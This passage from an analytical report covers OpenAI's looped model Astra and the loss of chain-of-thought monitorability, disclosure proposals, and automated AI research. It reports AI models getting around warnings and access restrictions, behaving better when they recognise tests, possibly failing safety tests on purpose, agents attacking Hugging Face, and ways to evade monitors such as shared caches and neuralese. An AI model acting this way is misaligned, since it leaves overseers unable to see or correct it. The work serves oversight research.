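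Some of the coverage also exaggerated what looping does. Kahn wrote that a looped transformer creates no chain of thought in natural language and that its final answer is its only readable output. Raschka pointed out in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that reusing layers does not by itself suppress the chain of thought. Looping adds hidden computation before each token, just as extra ordinary layers would. Astra does write a chain of thought, since OpenAI's monitors read it.

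Pachocki's factor of two rules out the most alarming designs, but outsiders can learn little else from it. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's number of layers, and a comparison with Sol, Astra's predecessor, would be more useful. If Sol were half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra were twice as deep as GPT-4, both would be within the stated range, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. Arike guesses in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent* (2026) that Astra uses three or four loops, assuming that a single pass through its layers is somewhat shallower than GPT-4 but at least half as deep.

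### Architecture, training or general ability

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the rise in controllability, but it doesn't say this in the system card about the whole decrease in monitorability. Korbak, now an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the wider decrease to more intelligent models and not to "architecture changes", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

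Several findings support him. A more able model needs to write less, and short chains account for most of the decrease. Korbak also found that over a few generations of OpenAI's models, controllability and the ability to do tasks without written reasoning rose together. GPT-6 Sol fits this pattern. It performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on cybersecurity tests, and its controllability was only 7 percentage points higher. But OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-6 Sol has the same architecture as Astra. If only Astra uses loops, the architectural explanation would fit these scores equally well.

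*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the change is too large for general ability alone to explain. Given Astra's overall capabilities, the paper's author would have expected a time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes without written reasoning, not 31. The rise from 3.6 minutes is a little over three doublings, which would take more than two years at the rate Redwood Research measured for Anthropic's leading models, one doubling every nine months. Contaminated test questions could explain some of the excess, but probably not all, since the separate estimate from a broader set of tasks was similar.

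Extra depth might fill part of the gap, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how much depth Astra gained or how much difference it made. Arike expects extra loops to improve a model's unwritten reasoning more slowly than the same number of new layers would, because the loops reuse the same weights.

Training is the remaining candidate explanation. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened in OpenAI's earlier models. Developers normally keep the architecture fixed during that stage, so architecture alone can't explain the rise, though it may have made it possible. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant reward depended directly on the text of the reasoning. The pressure could still have been indirect, since Drori and colleagues found that rewards for the output can also change the reasoning. Pachocki has described one way this could happen.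 Models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, so the line between supervised text and private reasoning becomes less clear. The pretraining data may also have contributed, because it may now include many descriptions of companies monitoring their models' reasoning.

Training and ability together seem to explain the published results better than a modest number of loops, but the evidence doesn't rule out some contribution from looping. OpenAI could learn a lot by training two smaller models that differ only in their loops and giving both the same tests. Outsiders can't run this comparison for Astra without knowing its design.

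Many critics worried less about Astra itself than about what might follow. Kahn spoke to several who feared that OpenAI had made the technique respectable and that competitors would take it further. Arike sees no reason why a 32-layer model looped twice should be harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. But adding ordinary layers makes training slower and more expensive, and developers can't add more after training. They can train a looped model mostly with few loops and increase the number later, as Geiping and colleagues did with Huginn. If many loops turn out to be useful, a company under competitive pressure could adopt them quickly. So far, larger models have tended to use fewer loops. According to an AI-written summary of the research that Arike cites, the largest looped model published by July 2026 had 20 billion weights and used only two loops, far fewer than Huginn.

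### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment, which means training the model to behave as intended, the "primary lever" against misbehaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. OpenAI now monitors all work in which Astra uses tools, both inside the company and for customers, and its monitors read the model's actions as well as its reasoning. The system card argues that highly destructive actions would usually expose the model's misbehaviour even if monitors couldn't see its reasoning, but concedes that actions are much less informative about subtler misconduct. For example, if a model does badly on a safety test, its actions alone may not show whether it failed on purpose.

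This defence depends on Astra being better aligned than Sol, and some of the evidence for that comes from reading Astra's chain of thought. OpenAI had each model redo 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The monitor judged the models by their reasoning, so if Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor may have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor* makes this objection to several of the card's alignment results.

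Tests that score only actions avoid the problem. In one, the model met a warning or access restriction partway through a task. Astra tried to get around it in 19 per cent of runs, and Sol in 64 per cent. However, Astra may behave better in tests partly because it recognises them. In the replayed coding tasks, its reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, found such remarks in 41 to 51 per cent of its own samples. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had found were not substantial evidence either way.

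Written reasoning is also hard to replace when investigating an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

OpenAI's staff disagree about how much to rely on chains of thought. Achiam argued that they were always too fragile to be the backstop for long-term safety, and that the industry shouldn't make their legibility a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a useful tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early when nothing can replace it. Both could be right, since Achiam was talking about the long term and Shavit about the period before a replacement exists. Taylor and colleagues found that methods for reading a model's internals were not yet mature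 enough to compensate, which supports Shavit's view that there is no replacement yet.

OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. Gizmodo noted that the company did not say how it might define that limit.

### Proposals from before the release

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) recommended four norms to AI developers. Under these norms, developers would avoid training chains of thought to look nice, develop and publish tests of monitorability, and use the scores when choosing algorithms, data and architectures. They would also prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial computation, at least until interpretability methods offer similar insight.

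That last norm is the closest the industry had come to a rule about architecture, but it applies only "all else equal", and the brief says that other considerations may override it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report about Astra was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines, but the brief doesn't draw such a line. A model with three or four loops would still have to write out its longest reasoning, so OpenAI could argue that Astra satisfies the norm even if the report is accurate. A developer with a much deeper design could argue that its better performance meant all else was not equal.

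In *Loss of Oversight*, published in May, Taylor and colleagues drew on their 25 expert interviews to examine five sources of evidence about an AI system: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal activations, its memory, and training that makes it more honest about itself. They identified more than twenty ways these sources could become less useful, and rated the main ones for likelihood and severity.

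A rating of "likely" means a 55 to 75 per cent chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI systems fully automate AI research. Severity ranges from low to extremely high, and the highest rating means the problem would substantially compromise a source of evidence and leave no clear fallback. The ratings are the institute's judgements. They don't cover systems far more capable than people, so a superintelligence could be harder to oversee than even the worst ratings suggest.

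Taylor explains that each of these problems is uncertain but that, taken together, they make some loss of oversight likely unless developers act. Suppose there were twenty possible problems, each with only a 10 per cent chance of occurring, and all independent of one another. The chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

or 88 per cent. The real problems are not independent, because greater capability could bring on several at once. That makes it less likely that at least one will occur but more likely that several sources of evidence will fail together. For the same reason, the institute recommends that developers use several methods of oversight that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons, and keep the most informative ones out of training.

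It also recommends that developers measure the properties their safety arguments depend on, forecast how these will change, and publish the results. One of its examples is what a model can do in a single forward pass. Four months later, this was one of the measures on which Astra differed most from Sol.

### Redwood Research's three requests

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what companies should disclose. It covers general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes that a company uses only internally. Redwood wants outsiders to learn about a worrying design while the company can still easily drop it.

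The first request is that companies regularly report how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, and that an independent evaluator check the reports. Redwood suggests reporting opaque serial depth, which a company could express as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated the same way. The evaluator might not have to see the architecture. Interviews with employees might be enough, if employees could also report false statements to the evaluator in confidence.

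Pachocki's statement about GPT-4 was already a rough version of such a report. Under Redwood's proposal, OpenAI would instead compare its model with one whose design anyone can examine. It would also publish its method of calculation, and someone outside the company would check the result.

Companies could also report what their models can do without written reasoning, compared with their overall ability. Suppose a 10-point rise on a general capability index has usually come with an 8-point rise on the same index when models can't write out their reasoning. If a new architecture raises the first score by 10 points and the second by 20, it has probably increased latent reasoning by much more than general progress would.

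Second, Redwood asks for evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training. Companies would publish their views and results, and independent experts would see the unredacted data, run further experiments and report to the public. Redwood suggests doing this about every six months, and perhaps whenever a new method greatly increases opaque depth. The request would cover a comparison of models with and without loops, which could help settle the argument about Astra.

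The third request is that each company publish a policy explaining which designs it considers risky, what test results would convince it that such a design can be monitored, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. Each company would also say roughly how much computing power and how many researchers it devotes to risky designs.

### Commitments, law and objections

OpenAI has gone some way towards meeting the Forum's first norm and Redwood's second request. It published detailed monitorability results that reflect badly on its own product, included the UK AI Security Institute's findings in the system card, and says it remains committed to maintaining monitorability. On architecture, it has offered only Pachocki's statement and a promise of more detail. Korbak said he would love the leading companies to commit jointly to never training a large recurrent model that people can't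 monitor, and his colleague Jasmine Wang also called for a commitment across companies. These were personal appeals by employees and do not bind OpenAI or other companies.

The European Union's AI Act may already give regulators part of this information. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers of general-purpose models to document their architecture and give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. This is much less than the public, independently checked reports that Redwood wants. In the American debate over Astra, people on several sides spoke of mandatory audits as something still to be created. The policy writer Dean Ball compared the situation to investors arguing about a company's finances on social media because no audited accounts existed. Pachocki has called for widely mandated safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

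The most obvious objection is that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Redwood Research accepts that its proposal would require companies to share some intellectual property, and argues that the public interest justifies it. Achiam is concerned that publishing technical methods helps other developers build equally powerful systems sooner, and would allow it only where the public interest is extraordinary. His argument is stronger against publishing a model's design than against publishing its depth, since a competitor who learns that one model is twice as deep as another learns little about how to build it. Competitors would learn more from a report that a much deeper model worked well, because they would then know the approach was worth trying.

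Competition could also undermine a voluntary scheme. If deeper models perform better, a company that holds back will lose customers to one that doesn't. Kahn adds that companies also benefit from less visible reasoning because it makes a model harder for rivals to copy by training on its outputs. Disclosure can't remove these pressures, but it could prevent companies from acting on false beliefs about one another. In a social media post, Pachocki said he wanted to stop "confused reporting" from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor, but a verified figure would have been a better answer to that reporting.

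The hardest objection to answer is that the proposed measures could fail to detect when AI systems become harder to monitor. Redwood acknowledges that agents could share parts of their caches, and so communicate in a form people can't read, with only a small increase in depth. Astra may be a more immediate example. If OpenAI is right about why Astra's reasoning became substantially harder to monitor, a report on opaque depth would have shown little change. Redwood's comparison of ability with and without written reasoning would probably have detected the change, but it could not have shown whether architecture was responsible.

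## AI systems that help design their successors, 1965 to 2026

So far, people have chosen the architectures and training methods of leading AI systems. Their developers now describe a route to superintelligence in which AI systems do more and more of this work, until one can design its successor without human help.

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He also hoped the machine would be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Overseers who relied on its advice would need some reason to believe it.

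### When faster research keeps getting faster

Good's last step doesn't follow automatically. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that there may be no explosion if good ideas become harder to find or if a shortage of inputs such as chips or data holds the research back. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up even if developers stopped adding researchers and computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

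It depends on a loop in which better AI speeds up research, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce better AI. The strength of the loop is

return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of efficiency on AI ability

and the acceleration sustains itself if the result is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort has also tripled. If that pattern holds, developers have to double their research effort every time efficiency doubles, just to keep up the same pace. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. Each point has recently raised research productivity by about 9 per cent, so 4.5 points multiply it by about 1.5. That falls short of the doubling required. In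 the formula, the strength of the loop is

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

Each point would have to raise productivity by about 15 per cent for the loop to sustain itself.

The 9 per cent figure is a rough estimate based on AI engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. A loop that passes the threshold could fall back below it. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 to 1.1, but further improvements to that process can save at most another 0.1. Progress would then slow unless AI also improved the other process.

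### One program or many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI research doesn't need the single, self-rewriting program that people who worried about Good's explosion often imagined. The work consists of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips. Separate AI services could do each of these and deliver fixed products that people could test before using. A self-rewriting agent would be harder to build than this collection of services, which might produce one but wouldn't need one.

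Suppose one service proposes a change to a training algorithm, another writes the code, and a third tests it on a small model. Even if an overseer can't interpret the weights of any of these services, she can read the proposal and the code, rerun the test, and make sure the testing service isn't told which service proposed the change. Drexler calls this functional transparency. People decide how much computing power each part gets, which other parts it can communicate with, and whether it can change, so they can understand the structure of the system even if every part is opaque.

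This is an advantage over a single program that rewrites itself, but the overseer still can't follow the reasoning inside each service. She might know that a proposal passed its tests without knowing why the service made it. She would know much less if the services began sending each other activations instead of text.

Drexler expected people to guide application development closely but thought basic research could proceed quickly and safely with relatively little guidance. He counted work on better architectures as basic research. An architecture can determine how much overseers see in every application built on it, so leaving the choice of architecture to AI services would remove people from one of the decisions that matter most for transparency.

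Current practice only partly matches what Drexler described. Developers release fixed versions of their models, and people still set the goals. But Anthropic's agents can delegate hours of work to one another, and most are copies of a few general models, so an agent that checks another's work may have the same blind spots.

### What companies measure about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

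Claude does best when someone else has set the goal and decided how to score the result. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer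 cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Claude's judgement about what to do next is harder to assess. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, asked its models what they would have done instead, and had another copy of Claude compare the answers with the researcher's choices. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, a copy of Claude rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time.

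In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Using Slack messages and other internal records, Anthropic found that the share of work Claude led had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous.

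The rise is too large to dismiss, but the exact percentage depends on how Anthropic divides up the work and judges who led it, and there is no standard method for this. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. The announcement relied on OpenAI's own measurements. The company's next goal is to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

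### METR's outside assessment

The best independent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power and unreleased models. METR took no payment for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

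METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

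The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic's employees put their own gain much higher, at about 12 times in informal polls, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. People often overestimate how much AI helps them, and a researcher who works faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

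Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

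A doubled pace is consistent with the finding that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, because further acceleration can still depend on more researchers and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues also published their calculation in September, before METR finished its work, and relied on public data. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident and had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times.

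METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### What automated research might choose

These figures measure how much research AI does and how fast progress is, but not whether the resulting systems are easier or harder to understand.

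*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known warning that AI systems designed with the help of AI will be harder to read. It follows a company whose automated researchers make a series of discoveries in early 2027. One of these is a form of neuralese, which lets a model reason mainly in its internal activations instead of in English. The model performs better, but people must either ask it to translate its thoughts or study them with limited tools. A later model's neuralese is as hard for its predecessor to read as the predecessor's was for people. In one of the two endings, the company returns to models that reason in English.

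In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi considers METR's estimate several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. If so, this supports the scenario's forecast of speed but not its forecast of neuralese. No developer appears to have reported an AI system doing research that independently chose latent over written reasoning.

An automated search for better AI designs could plausibly favor ones whose reasoning overseers can't read. Suppose it compares two designs, one that reasons in text and scores 70 on a set of tests, and another that reasons in activations and scores 73. If the search selects only on score, it will choose the second. A human team might do the same, but someone on the team could object that the monitors, which read text, would stop working. An automated search will account for this only if its developers include it in the selection criteria.

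Cunningham and colleagues think AI will help most where checking results takes little compute, such as making existing software run faster, and less with architectures, where checking takes much more. A design that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so a convincing test can require a large training run. If they are right, early automation will mostly improve existing designs, and AI-designed architectures will come later. However, Anthropic suggests that developers may need an architecture to replace the transformer if current methods stop improving. They would then have a strong incentive to spend more on the search for one.

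### Readability as a search criterion

Developers could instead tell the search to prefer readable designs. An early precedent is Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, which describes AI improvement as an operation with an adjustable goal:

Improve(AI that does the work, AI to be improved, measure of improvement) → new AI

The search would normally measure systems by their ability. Drexler proposed measuring size instead, to find the smallest system that could still learn a wide range of tasks. A small learner would contain little knowledge of the world, so people could control what they taught it. He assumed that its workings would remain opaque, and even a very short program can be hard to understand. But the same search could use readability as its measure.

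For instance, developers could reject any design that can take more than 20,000 steps in a row without passing through readable text. This number of steps is called the design's opaque serial depth. If the text-based design in the earlier example has a depth of 5,000 and the other has a depth of 5 million, the search will choose the text-based design even though it scores three points lower. This requires no new technology, since software can already estimate depth from an architecture.

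An automated search would also be good at finding flaws in the measure, and might discover shared caches, the loophole that Redwood Research acknowledged. If the score measured how clear the written reasoning looks, the search might settle on designs that give clear but misleading explanations. Developers could keep some tests out of the search and apply them only to the final design. But if they repeatedly rejected the chosen design and searched again, they would gradually select for designs that passed those tests too.

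### Whether people would still understand the work

Until now, the makers of a neural network have known how they designed and trained it, even when they couldn't interpret its weights. Automated research could leave them knowing less about its design and training.

Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because its agents write code faster than people can review it. The company now also has Claude review every proposed change, and estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." After examining internal data, METR and Anthropic researchers were still uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence on why progress had accelerated.

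The volume of work also limits how much of it people can read. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked all their actions and blocked about one in 47,000 decisions. Mint reports that another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. That system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people received at most about one in a million through it.

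None of this shows that the agents have misled anyone about their research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the concern that future systems could sabotage alignment experiments or interfere with the training of later models. Anthropic raises the possibility that today's rare cases of misalignment could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. These are projections, but they explain why losing track of the design process could be worse than losing track of ordinary software. A hidden flaw could carry over into the next system, which might then help design the one after that.

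Automated research also leaves a more complete record than human research usually does. Developers can save every instruction, code change and test result, along with copies of each model during training. Drexler noted in 2015 that such records let people retrace a system's development and try a different path from an earlier point. This would help if something went wrong, provided that the record included the important reasoning and a person or trustworthy tool could find it.

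The most hopeful possibility is that AI systems that do research will make it easy to reverse-engineer models. Working out circuits by hand is slow, and a leading model might contain millions of them, but thousands of AI agents could work on them at once. Agents have already used natural language autoencoders in an audit, so this is not entirely speculative.

But Claude's agents did so well on the supervision problem partly because people had given them a clear score, and interpretability has few such scores. An agent could produce plausible explanations of a model's circuits faster than anyone could find out which were wrong. Agents will probably make the fastest progress where researchers can test an explanation by intervening in the network, as they did with the rabbit and the mouse.

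Developers would also have to assign the agents to this work. In one week of July, about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. For the research and development that AI carried out, the share was about 12 per cent. Both figures cover all safety work, not only interpretability. Business Today reports that Anthropic considers the figures conservative, and that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.
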